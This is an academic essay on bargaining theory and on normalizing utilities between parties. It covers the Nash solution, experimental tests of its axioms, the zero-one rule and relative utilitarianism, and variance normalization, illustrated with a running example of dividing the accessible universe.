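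The weights are therefore closer to terms of an agreement than to measures of need, and they depend on what is feasible and what would happen without an agreement. A mediator can't justify the Nash outcome to B by saying that it maximizes a fairly weighted total, because the weights came from that outcome. The mediator has to justify it in another way, such as by appealing to the axioms or the model of haggling. If B complains that the disagreement point was unfair, calculating the weights doesn't answer that complaint.

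### How people bargain when they can see each other's payoffs

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 30 pairs of male undergraduates, who bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. Another ten pairs also split it equally, even though one player could receive at most 60 cents, which fits independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given that player only 37.5 cents.

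The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to one player and one cent to the other. Scale invariance requires 30 chips each, for payoffs of 60 and 30 cents. Every pair gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so both earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen had predicted an equal division of the chips. They concluded that the players were comparing their payoffs.

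Their test treats money as utility, which is only an approximation. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided the problem of attitudes to risk by having players bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. If the prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, a player's expected utility equals their share of the tickets, however cautious they are.

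In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The Nash solution divides the tickets equally, while equal expected winnings require a 75–25 split. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets on average. Among the 8 pairs in which each player knew only their own prize, the split was close to equal, with an average difference of 2.5 points in the other direction. Nydegger (1977) had also found, in *Independent utility scaling and the nash bargaining model*, that scale invariance seemed to hold when he repeated the earlier experiment with separately constructed utility scales, which made it harder for players to compare their payoffs.

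Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment, with 184 games, points to an explanation for this other than people obeying scale invariance whenever they can't compare payoffs. In some games, the players could divide 100 chips one for one. In others, the first player could get up to 150 chips and the second up to 75, and the first had to give up two chips for the second to gain one. If players divide the chips equally in the first kind of game, scale invariance requires that the first player get 75 chips and the second 37.5 in the other kind.

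Players who knew only the value of their own chips still split the chips almost equally, because they could all see the chips. The average differences were between 2 and 7 chips. When players could also see that one player's chips were worth three times as much, they moved towards equal money, and 37 of the 41 efficient agreements lay between equal chips and equal money.

The most thorough replication, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), found the same pattern among 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. When every hen laid one egg, nearly all pairs took 75 hens each. When one player's hens laid two eggs, most pairs gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, which equalized their earnings. Under scale invariance, each player would still have received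 75.

Some players gave up money for equality. In one version, if the players failed to agree, one got 180 euro cents or yen and the other got 30. The most common agreement was still 100 each, and more than half of all agreements gave someone less than they would have received without an agreement. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the results poorly. On average, the most accurate rule was to divide the money equally unless that left someone with less than their disagreement payoff, in which case that person got exactly that payoff.

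The Nash solution has done better elsewhere. In *Assessing the Predictive Accuracy of Two Utility-Based Theories*, Eliashberg, LaTour and colleagues simulated negotiations between firms in a marketing channel, varying the firms' power and information. Nash's theory predicted the outcomes better than a rival theory of group decisions, and both did much better than a random model. This is evidence that the Nash solution can help predict outcomes, but the study didn't compare it with a rule that equalizes money.

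None of these experiments refutes scale invariance as a principle for an arbitrator. A player who dislikes unequal pay doesn't get utility only from their own earnings, so a rule can fail when applied to money and still hold for utility. Paying in lottery tickets corrects for attitudes to risk but not for a dislike of unequal pay. The Nash solution is often defended as a description of what people would agree to anyway. The results do count against that defence, because people use a common unit when they can see one.

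### What people call the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to judge compromises between others. Each question described three equally large groups and three health proposals, which might, for example, shorten waiting times or reduce the cost of a visit. In one question, the second proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and the third saved each group $51. The second proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the third has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

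When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Guessing would have produced 72 for each. The preference for the product grew when participants also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, with 165 answers matching the product and 26 matching the sum. Participants also preferred the product's choice to the choices of a rule that helps the worst-off group most and a rule that uses the sum with a penalty for inequality.

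In the study's randomly generated problems, the sum and the product disagreed about 17% of the time, so the choice between them would matter fairly often if real problems resembled these. GPT-4, the strongest language model in the study, favoured the product even more than people did. But on the simpler set of questions, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 usually chose it no more often than chance.

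These answers support the Nash product over the sum, but they aren't evidence for scale invariance. Every group's benefit was in the same unit, so participants who chose $51 for everyone may have compared the groups directly. A test of scale invariance would multiply one group's benefits by ten under every proposal and check whether people still chose the same one. The product would still be highest for the same proposal, but people who care about equal benefits might well choose a different one.

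## Range normalization, which equates every party's worst and best outcomes

When parties have no money or chips to compare, one simple way to create a common unit is to give every party a scale of the same length. Range normalization assigns 0 to a party's worst outcome and 1 to its best. If *u* is any utility function for the party, the normalized utility of an outcome *x* is

(*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*).

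The normalized utilities are the same whichever scale we start from. On one of Alice's scales, a week at home was worth 20, the sea 90 and the mountains 120. The formula gives the sea (90 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.7, which is also its value on her other scale. Range normalization also assumes that moving from the worst outcome to the best counts equally for everyone.

### The zero-one rule

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule. Fleurbaey and Zuber report in *Fair Utilitarianism* (2017) that Kenneth Arrow attributed it in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. They add that the idea arguably dates from the start of modern utility theory, because the standard way to construct a utility function assigns fixed utilities to two outcomes and measures the rest by gambles between them. Many authors have proposed the rule since, and almost as many have criticized it. In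 2000 Ted Lockhart applied it to moral theories, for people unsure which theory is right.

Relative utilitarianism adds the normalized utilities and chooses the option with the largest total. In the running example, A's and B's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism gives A 75% of the accessible universe, the same as the utilitarian solution on the original scales. If we multiply B's utility by ten, normalization divides it by ten, so A still gets 75%.

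The formula doesn't specify which outcomes to consider when finding the best and worst. Bargaining theory usually assigns 0 to the disagreement point instead of the worst outcome, and 1 to a party's best outcome that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. This can change the agreement. Suppose again that A would hold a quarter of the universe if talks failed and B would get nothing. If we measure from worst to best, both ranges are still 1 and A gets 75%. If we measure from the disagreement point, A's greatest gain is 0.75 and B's is √0.75, or about 0.87. Dividing by these gains increases A's weight relative to B's, so A gets 81.3%.

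### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a choice among the available outcomes not depend on people's preferences about unavailable ones. Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that if people have preferences over lotteries and Arrow's conditions are suitably weakened, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies them.

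Peitler and Schlag use an example by Pearce to explain why Arrow's condition should be weakened. Under plan *x*, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under plan *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer *x*. If we may use only the children's preferences between *x* and *y*, we can't take into account that each of the four would much rather lose a toy than die.

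If we measure ranges over *x* and *y* alone, *x* wins by 4 to 1, and a child dies so that four others can have one more toy each. Peitler and Schlag therefore add imaginary outcomes in which one of the four dies instead. Over all these outcomes, *x* scores 1 for each of the four and 0 for the fifth, a total of 4, while *y* scores almost 1 for every child, a total of nearly 5.

Arrow's framework combines two demands. The planner must ignore preferences about unavailable outcomes, and the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on what else is available. An impartial planner who obeys the expected-utility axioms and respects unanimous preferences can't meet both. Relaxing the first demand leads to relative utilitarianism with ranges measured over all possible outcomes, which is also Dhillon and Mertens's rule. Relaxing the second leads to ranges measured over the available outcomes. Under either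 relaxed demand, the planner must still ignore an outcome if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. Such an outcome lies within everyone's range, so only people's best and worst outcomes can affect the scale.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from respect for unanimous preferences and three simpler axioms. Separability requires the relative weight of two people to depend only on their own preferences, so nobody gets extra weight for being in a minority. Invariance requires weights to stay the same when people change their minds only about outcomes that everyone finds equivalent to lotteries over the rest. Together with separability, this prevents the planner from discounting people for bad taste. Anonymity then makes the remaining weights equal. Börgers and Choo offer these axioms as a description of a planner's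 choices and don't argue that planners should obey them.

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, asks which axiom introduces comparisons between people into a theory that starts without them. If she had to pick one, she would pick anonymity, because it rules out different scales for different people. But anonymity alone doesn't lead to the zero-one rule, since we could also treat people alike by giving everyone's utilities the same average distance from their worst outcome. Invariance excludes that method because the average depends on middling outcomes. Someone who thinks middling outcomes should affect the scale therefore has a reason to reject invariance, and the theorem gives them no independent reason to accept it.

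### Relative utilitarianism as a bargaining solution

In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato considers an arbitrator who must choose among bargaining solutions. The arbitrator prefers one solution to another if it is sometimes better for someone and never worse for anyone. Mixing two solutions with the same third solution doesn't change which of the two she prefers, even if the mixing probability varies from problem to problem. She is also indifferent about which party always gets its greatest possible gain while everyone else stays at the disagreement point.

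With the greatest gains set to 1, those last two results are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since she is indifferent between them, she is also indifferent among all lotteries over them, which lie on the line *g* + *h* = 1. The mixing condition extends this comparison to other outcomes, so she values them by their total gain. Pivato proves that relative utilitarianism is the only solution that is unbeaten under every ranking that meets the three conditions. This result depends heavily on the final condition, which a critic of the zero-one rule would reject because it treats total victory for A and total victory for B as equally good.

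His second argument concerns someone who faces an endless random series of bargaining problems and is equally likely to occupy each party's position. Among scale-invariant solutions, relative utilitarianism gives this person the highest expected utility, ahead of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The proof covers certain probability distributions over future problems, so the argument depends on whether real problems follow one of them.

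Peitler's six axioms incorporate his objection to coin tosses and determine relative utilitarianism measured from the disagreement point. His solutions may select several tied outcomes.

- **No benefit of randomization.** An outcome selected when lotteries are unavailable is still selected when they become available.
- **Convexity.** When lotteries are available, any lottery over two selected outcomes is also selected.
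- **Pareto optimality.** Every selected outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- **Invariance.** The solution is scale invariant.
- **Weak symmetry.** If the feasible set looks the same when the parties swap places, so does the set of selected outcomes.
- **Weak independence.** If some outcomes become unavailable but each party's greatest possible gain stays the same, the selected outcomes that remain are still the ones selected.

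The Nash solution satisfies all of these except the first. Suppose two plans give A and B gains of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and they can't use lotteries. Both plans have a product of 0.5, so the Nash solution selects both. If A and B can toss a coin between the plans, each has an expected gain of 0.75. The product is then 0.5625, so the Nash solution selects only the toss. Under relative utilitarianism, all three options tie with a sum of 1.5.

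Peitler's proof for two parties resembles Nash's and can be followed in the running example, where the largest total is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Suppose a second problem has (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) as its best plans, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) as the only other possibilities. Pareto optimality and weak symmetry select both of the best plans. If lotteries become available, the first axiom keeps both plans and convexity adds every lottery between them, so the selected outcomes form a segment of the line *g* + *h* = 1.25. The feasible set of the running example fits inside this larger problem, has the same greatest gains, and touches the segment only at (0.75, 0.5). Weak independence therefore selects that point, which gives A 75%.

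A defender of the Nash solution can reply that an AI can always draw a random number, so it never faces a problem without lotteries and the first axiom excludes nothing. This reply doesn't answer Peitler's objection to coin tosses, because the Nash solution still selects only the coin toss when one indivisible item must go to Alice or Bob.

Relative utilitarianism violates Nash's full independence axiom in the opposite direction from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose again that an obstacle prevents B from using more than half of the universe. B's greatest gain falls to 0.71, so normalization now multiplies B's utility by 1.41. This rescaling raised A's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalizes the normalized gains. Relative utilitarianism maximizes the sum of those gains, so making B's best outcome worse lowers A's share from 75% to 50% and gives B all that it can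 use.

### The Nash outcome lies between the two

In 1982 Cao proved that, for two parties, the Nash outcome always lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian outcomes. In the running example, A gets 61.8% under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 66.7% under Nash and 75% under relative utilitarianism.

When utilities are scaled so that each party's greatest gain is 1, A gains 0.667 and B gains 0.577 at the Nash outcome. A small transfer from B to A would raise A's gain by the same percentage as it lowers B's, so B would lose 0.577/0.667 = 0.866 units for each unit A gains. The transfer would therefore raise the total, which relative utilitarianism maximizes, so relative utilitarianism gives A more than the Nash solution does. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A less than the Nash solution does because it makes the two gains equal. The same reasoning applies whenever one party is ahead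 at the Nash outcome and the frontier is smooth.

Rachmilevitch tightened this result with a compromise that gives equal weight to the sum of the two normalized gains and to the smaller gain. The Nash outcome lies between this compromise and relative utilitarianism. In the running example, the compromise still selects 61.8%, so the new bound is no tighter. In the earlier example with four plans, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice and Bob 76.9 each, but the compromise and relative utilitarianism both choose the plan worth (100, 70), so the Nash solution must choose it too.

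The Nash outcome results when the weight on the total equals the smaller normalized gain divided by the larger. In the running example, that puts 86.6% of the weight on the total and 13.4% on the smaller gain. The weight on the total is always at least half, because the Nash solution gives each party at least half of its greatest gain. In this sense the Nash solution leans towards adding gains, but its division of the universe's resources is nearer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division than to the relative utilitarian one.

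### Objections to using only the extremes

Sen objected in 1970 that other systems are just as symmetric. One such system assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and scales the rest so that each person's utilities sum to 1. Suppose Alice's normalized utilities are 0 for home, 0.7 for the sea and 1 for the mountains, and Bob's are 1, 0.1 and 0. Under the zero-one rule, home and the mountains tie with a total of 1. Under Sen's alternative, home totals 0.91 and the mountains total 0.59, so they stay at home.

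*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this alternative is less even-handed than it looks, because it favours parties like Bob, most of whose outcomes are near the bottom of their range, over parties with the opposite preferences. The zero-one rule treats the two alike, but the paper rejects it too, because the rule ignores how a party's outcomes are distributed between the extremes.

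In its main example, Sophie is unsure which moral theory is right. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the absolutist theory, lying is among the worst options and refusing is among the best, so the choice spans that theory's whole range.

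Suppose her family has four members, and that a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1. Utilitarianism's range is then 20 billion, so saving the family counts for 4/20 billion, or 0.0000000002, after normalization. Multiplying by the 99% credence in utilitarianism barely changes this. The absolutist theory contributes 1% × 1 = 0.01 against lying, about 50 million times as much, and would outweigh utilitarianism even at a credence of 0.000001%. Similarly, in a bargain that weights parties by size, a small group that sorts every outcome into acceptable and unacceptable can outweigh a large group whose range includes a few extraordinary outcomes.

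We could avoid this result by measuring ranges only over the options at the door. Lying would then score 0.99 and refusing 0.01. But with two options, each party scores its favourite 1 and the other 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. Three parties with the rankings *XYZ*, *YZX* and *ZXY* would together choose *X* over *Y*, *Y* over *Z*, and *Z* over *X*. This method also prevents any party from treating one decision as more important than another, so four toys could outweigh a child's life.

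Measuring ranges more broadly also has a drawback. Suppose one possible outcome gives B a utility of −9 and is no better for A than getting nothing. Nobody would choose it, but it widens B's range from 1 to 10, so B's utility counts a tenth as much and A's share of the universe rises from 75% to 99.8%. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing that outcomes worse for everyone can affect the choice in this way, and avoids the problem by measuring ranges on the Pareto frontier. Measuring from the disagreement point also excludes B's −9 outcome, though an improvement in B's best outcome can still reduce B's weight.

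For the same reason, additional resources can harm the party that wants them. Suppose A and B divide two goods, and get nothing if they disagree. A values the first at 6 and the second at 4, while B values each at 5. Both ranges are 10, so relative utilitarianism gives A the first good and B the second. Then they find a third good, worth 3 to A and nothing to B. A's range grows to 13, so the first good's normalized value is now 6/13, or about 0.46, to A and 0.5 to B. B gets both original goods, A gets only the third, and A's utility falls from 6 to 3.

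Any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule will sometimes harm a party when resources grow, as Moulin's two-producer example showed. But if these goods can be divided, the Nash solution raises A's utility from 6 to 7.5 and B's from 5 to 6.25. Relative utilitarianism leaves A with less than a quarter of its greatest possible gain, whereas the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions guarantee at least half.

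Fleurbaey and Zuber raise a different objection, about attitudes to risk. In the running example, B is more cautious than A. Up to a quarter of the universe, each additional galaxy adds more to B's normalized utility than it would to A's, and beyond that it adds less. Priority therefore passes from B to A at 25%, and that point depends on the exact shapes of the utility curves. If B were more cautious still, with utility equal to the cube root of its share, B would get 19.2%. The Nash solution also penalizes this extra caution, reducing B's share from 33.3% to 25%. Fleurbaey and Zuber find it odd that greater caution raises a person's priority over part of the range and lowers it over the rest, with the change at a point that varies from pair to pair. They would instead equalize how much a little more consumption is worth to each person at the poverty line, which requires something like a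 poverty line that means the same for everyone.

### One person, one scale

Critics often say that best and worst outcomes don't mean the same thing to different people. If a rich person and a poor person gamble over a dollar, range normalization counts the dollar equally for both. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that people may differ in how much well-being they can achieve, but argue that a fair planner should treat them as though they didn't. They measure the strength of a preference by how much it changes the probability of getting one's best outcome instead of one's worst. If two people disagree with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the planner should be indifferent too. Adding this principle to Harsanyi's axioms yields relative utilitarianism. They quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote that the assumption of equal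 capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists seven reasons for normalizing, one of which compares normalized utilities to votes. If each voter has a total of 1 to spread over the alternatives, everyone has one vote and an equal say. This comparison fits a scale on which each party's utilities sum to 1 better than one on which they run from 0 to 1. Range voting is closer to the zero-to-one scale, because each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the largest total wins.

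Several of Aziz's other reasons support normalization in general more than the zero-one rule in particular. Any normalization restores scale invariance and stops a party from winning just by multiplying its reported utilities. Other reasons do favour a scale with a fixed maximum. We may care what fraction of their greatest possible happiness people get, or want to read a utility as the probability that someone will like an outcome. A fixed maximum is also convenient, since computer scientists can rarely prove that a method comes close to the largest total if utilities have no upper limit.

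The seventh reason, which Aziz considers neglected, requires no comparison between people. Suppose an outcome achieves 90% of the largest possible total of normalized utilities. Then no feasible outcome gives every party more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much utility, because its total would exceed the maximum. This remains true if we multiply any party's utility by a positive number. The guarantee is useful to someone who distrusts the zero-one rule, but the same proof works for a total on any other scale.

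The argument for the zero-one rule therefore relies mostly on the idea of an equal say, and what we conclude about Sophie's case depends on what an equal say means. Equal ranges give every party the same influence over a choice between its own best and worst outcomes, but not over ordinary choices, where an absolutist may have its whole range at stake and a utilitarian almost none.

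## Variance normalization, which equates the spread of every party's utility

Variance normalization gives every party's utilities the same spread around their average, so outcomes between the best and the worst also affect the scale. The measure of spread is the standard deviation. To calculate it, we find how far each outcome's utility lies from the party's average utility, square those distances, average the squares and take the square root. The average of the squares, before we take the root, is the variance. If a party's average utility is *μ* and its standard deviation is *σ*, the normalized utility of an outcome *x* is

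(*u*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*.

Every party's utility then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting *μ* doesn't change which outcome has the largest total, so only the division matters.

On the zero-to-one scale, Alice's utilities for home, the sea and the mountains were 0, 0.7 and 1, and Bob's were 1, 0.1 and 0. Their standard deviations are 0.419 and 0.450. After we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation and add the results, the mountains total 2.39, home 2.22 and the sea 1.89, so Alice and Bob go to the mountains. Home and the mountains tied under the zero-one rule, and the two stayed at home under Sen's alternative.

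In the running example, suppose that every division of the accessible universe counts equally. The standard deviation of utility is then 0.289 for A and 0.236 for B. B's is smaller because B values its first galaxies most, so most divisions leave it fairly near the top of its range. Normalization therefore stretches B's scale by 22% relative to A's, and maximizing the sum of the normalized utilities gives A 62.5% of the universe instead of 75%.

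Some accounts divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation, as Treutlein does in a worked example. This is not scale invariant, because multiplying B's utility by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, so B's normalized numbers become a tenth of what they were. In the running example, dividing by the variance gives A 43.8% on the original scale and 99.4% after the tenfold rescaling, while dividing by the standard deviation gives A 62.5% on both scales.

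Variance normalization uses all the outcomes, which reduces the weight of parties like the absolutist in Sophie's case. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. An absolutist assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest, while a utilitarian assigns 1 to one outcome, 0 to another and about 0.5 to all the others. The absolutist's standard deviation is 0.5 and the utilitarian's is about 0.07, so variance normalization multiplies the utilitarian's utilities by a factor about seven times as large as the absolutist's.

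### Equal distance from indifference

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two arguments that variance normalization provides an equal say. They write mainly about moral theories that someone finds equally likely, but intend the arguments to apply to people too. A normalization could be a claim about how strongly people care, a fair way to treat them whatever the truth about that, or a way to reach an equitable agreement when there is no such truth. The three authors disagree about whether an equal say is relevant to the first, but think it is clearly relevant to the other two.

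Their first argument starts from a party that is indifferent between all outcomes. Such a party adds the same amount to every total, so it has no influence on the choice. We can therefore measure a party's influence by how far its utility function is from indifference.

With two outcomes, we can draw a utility function as a point, with the utility of one outcome on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. Indifferent functions, which give both outcomes the same utility, form a diagonal line. If one party's function is at (−4, 1) and another's is at (3, 4), their distances from that line are 3.54 and 0.71 units, so the first party has five times as much influence before we rescale. With *n* outcomes, the graph has *n* dimensions. The nearest indifferent function assigns the party's average utility to every outcome, and the distance to it is √*n* times the standard deviation. Since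 *n* is the same for every party, equal distances require equal standard deviations.

This argument assumes that each decision has a finite number of options, that all options count equally, and that straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the right measure. Two other standard distances lead to different normalizations. If distance is the sum of the gaps between a party's utility function and an indifferent one, the nearest indifferent function sits at the party's median utility, and equal distances require equal mean absolute deviations from the median. If distance is only the largest gap, the nearest indifferent function sits halfway between the party's best and worst utilities, and equal distances require equal ranges. The zero-one rule equalizes ranges, so it also gives every party an equal say under this last definition of distance.

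Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct here. In its favour, they point out that it is the only distance that treats all directions in the graph alike, so distances stay the same if we rotate the axes. But each axis is the utility of one outcome, so a rotation mixes the utilities of different outcomes. It's hard to see why fairness between parties should depend on whether distances stay the same under that mixing.

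### Equal expected gain from a little more weight

Their second argument is based on voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when every way the others might vote is equally likely. Suppose the difference between everyone else's total normalized utilities for two outcomes is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. A party that prefers the first outcome by 2 units changes the result only if the others prefer the second by less than 2, which has a probability of 1%. A party that prefers the first by 4 units has a 2% chance. A party's chance of being decisive is proportional to the difference in its utility between the outcomes, so to give every party an equal chance, their utilities must have the same average difference between two randomly chosen outcomes.

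A party also cares how much it gains when it is decisive. The first party would gain 2 units and the second would gain 4, so their expected gains are 0.02 and 0.08. Doubling the difference in utility quadruples the expected gain. For the parties to have equal expected gains, the average squared difference in utility between two randomly chosen outcomes must therefore be the same for each party. That average is always twice the variance.

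The full proof is based on what each party would gain from a tiny increase in its weight. It assumes that nothing we know about the other parties favours one outcome over another, that their totals vary smoothly, and that knowing one option is available in a decision tells us nothing about which others are. Treutlein calls these ignorance assumptions relatively strong. They fit someone who designs a rule before learning what anybody wants. Once the parties' preferences are known, a party with unusual wishes may almost never be decisive, however we scale its utility.

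The proof also measures each party's expected gain on the normalized scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say this doesn't sound like a strong constraint, but it makes the argument partly circular. Someone who doubts that one standard deviation for A is worth the same as one for B has no reason to think that equal numbers mean equal gains. The proof shows that, under this definition of fairness, variance normalization is the only normalization that is fair by its own standard.

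They tentatively prefer variance normalization because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument. Each alternative has at most one argument in its favor. The table shows what each method gives A in the running example, with every division counted equally.

| Quantity that is the same for every party | A's share (%) |
|---|---|
| Best minus worst (the zero-one rule) | 75.0 |
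| Standard deviation (variance normalization) | 62.5 |
| Average difference between two random outcomes | 60.9 |
| Average distance from the median | 59.0 |
| Average minus worst (Sen's alternative) | 85.9 |
| Best minus average | 43.8 |

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned the last method when he argued that the zero-one rule was arbitrary. The zero-one rule favours parties that find most outcomes nearly as good as their best, while Sen's alternative favours parties that find most outcomes nearly as bad as their worst. Neither method matches any natural distance from indifference.

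The first four methods treat those two kinds of party much more evenly, but they differ greatly in how they treat a party that cares about something rare. Suppose a party assigns 1 to one outcome in a million and 0 to the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.001, so after variance normalization that outcome is worth 1,000 units more than any other. If a second party assigns 1 to half of all outcomes and 0 to the other half, the two halves differ by only 2 units. When the rare outcome is available, the first party can therefore outvote 499 parties like the second. If we equate average distances from the median instead, it can outvote almost 500,000. Under the zero-one rule, it can't outvote even one. Variance normalization removes the absolutist's excessive influence over ordinary choices, but it gives a party that cares only about one rare outcome enormous influence over whether that outcome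 is chosen.

### Spread depends on how we weight the outcomes

A standard deviation depends on how the outcomes are weighted. For Alice and Bob's trip, we gave each of the three holidays a weight of one third. Suppose the travel agent now lists the mountains as five separate cabins, each exactly as good to both of them as the original week in the mountains. With seven equally weighted outcomes instead of three, the standard deviations become 0.348 for Alice and 0.346 for Bob. Home now totals 2.89 and each cabin totals 2.87, so Alice and Bob stay at home only because the agent split the mountain holiday into five listings.

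Duplicates don't affect the zero-one rule, because they leave the best and worst outcomes unchanged. To avoid the problem under variance normalization, we need a probability measure over outcomes, meaning a set of weights that add up to 1. For example, we could give the five cabins a combined weight of one third. But we can't derive that weight from Alice's or Bob's preferences.

The choice of measure can determine most of the outcome. A's 62.5% of the accessible universe came from a uniform measure, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of A's share. A gets 96.25% if the measure covers only divisions that leave B at most a tenth, and 5.0% if it covers only those that leave A at most a tenth. More generally, when the measure is uniform over B's share from zero up to some maximum, B gets 37.5% of that maximum.

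We can obtain nearly any division by using a measure that covers only divisions very close to it. Over such a small interval, each party's utility is almost a straight line, so its standard deviation is proportional to how much the party gains from a little more of the universe. Once the standard deviations are equal, moving a little from one party to the other lowers the first party's utility about as much as it raises the second's. The sum of utilities is largest where these changes balance, so the division that maximizes it is in or very near the interval.

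A measure over outcomes can be uniform in different respects, and the choice affects the parties' shares. Suppose A's territory is a sphere that expands from Earth until it fills the accessible universe. A gets 62.5% if we spread the measure evenly over the sphere's volume, but 52.4% if we spread it evenly over the radius.

### Which measure over possible futures?

One answer is to count only the options in the decision at hand. This is easy to apply, but it can lead to cycles of choices, as it did under the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that such cycles can arise under every method of this kind.

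One proposal is to equate each party's expected spread of utility over all the decisions that the chooser might face. The expectation uses the chooser's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. If it used the chooser's current beliefs, the exchange rate between parties would change as the chooser learned and acted, and the chooser might then pick an option knowing that it would soon wish it had chosen differently.

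A fundamental prior is stable but difficult to use, because we would need to know roughly where an option ranks among all possible options, and we usually don't. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not which procedure people should follow. An AI that has to calculate the agreement needs a procedure as well.

People may also have different priors. If A thinks that most possible futures leave B with very little, A's prior leads to a larger share for A than B's prior does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord answer that combining people's preferences already requires a single set of probabilities, so variance normalization creates no additional problem. Critch's result about parties with different beliefs supports their premise. But probabilities about facts also help the parties predict what a policy will do, and evidence can correct them,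 which isn't possible for a prior that ignores evidence by definition. A and B could agree about the consequences of every policy and still have no way to settle how much weight to give futures that neither expects nor would choose.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, compare two parties using only the measure. A party's utility for an outcome is the share of all possible outcomes that it considers no better. Because both parties use the same measure, a utility of 0.9 means the top tenth of possible outcomes for each of them. The compromise is the outcome that maximizes the lower of the two utilities.

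Their opening example, a dispute between the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus over a policy between 0 and 1, has the same utility curves as the running example. If the measure is uniform, A's new utility is its share *s* and B's is 1 − *s*, so each gets half of the accessible universe. B's caution no longer affects the split, because the method uses only how B ranks the divisions. If nearly all of the measure lies on divisions that leave B at most a tenth, A gets about 95%, close to the 96.25% from variance normalization.

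The "multimatum" in the title is a procedure that leads the parties to this compromise without anyone else knowing their preferences. A first offers a set of divisions. B can pick one of them, or reject the offer and propose another set that is at least as large by the measure. A must then pick from B's set. Suppose A offers every division that gives A at least 70%. That set has a measure of 0.3, so B can reject it and offer every division that gives A at most 30%. A's best offer is therefore every division that gives A at least half. B picks the equal division, since rejecting the offer would leave B with no more than half.

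This makes a chosen measure easy to apply but doesn't narrow the choice of measure. Echenique and Núñez prove that any outcome on the Pareto frontier can be the compromise under some measure, as long as it is neither party's favourite. They say that the measure should be a natural and accepted way to judge the size of a set of options, and leave deriving one from first principles to future work. Their model also covers only two parties, has no disagreement point, and excludes absolutists who are indifferent between many outcomes.

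### When the largest sum leaves a party worse off

Even if the parties agree on a measure, one of them might refuse the outcome with the largest normalized total. Treutlein raises this objection to Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion of using variance normalization for compromise between distant agents. In Treutlein's example, two players each choose between two actions, and each player's utility is the sum of what the two chosen actions give it.

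| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish | Alternative | −3 | −1 |
| Alternative | Selfish | −1 | 3 |
| Alternative | Alternative | −4 | 2 |

Without a compromise, both players act selfishly and get 0. If the four outcomes count equally, player 1's average utility is −2 and player 2's is 1. Their standard deviations are both 1.58, so normalization has the same effect as adding the original numbers. The largest total is 2, in the third row, where player 1 gives up 1 unit so that player 2 can gain 3. Player 1 would do better to refuse. (Treutlein divides by the variance, but since the variances are also equal, this doesn't change the result.)

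Every other outcome is worse for player 1 than the selfish one, so no compromise could help player 1 here. Maximizing the sum can therefore require a player to make a sacrifice even when the players have nothing to bargain about. The same problem can arise when both parties could gain. Suppose that A would hold 70% of the accessible universe if talks failed, and B would get nothing. Giving A 85% and B 15% would leave both better off, but variance normalization with a uniform measure gives A only 62.5%, which A would refuse.

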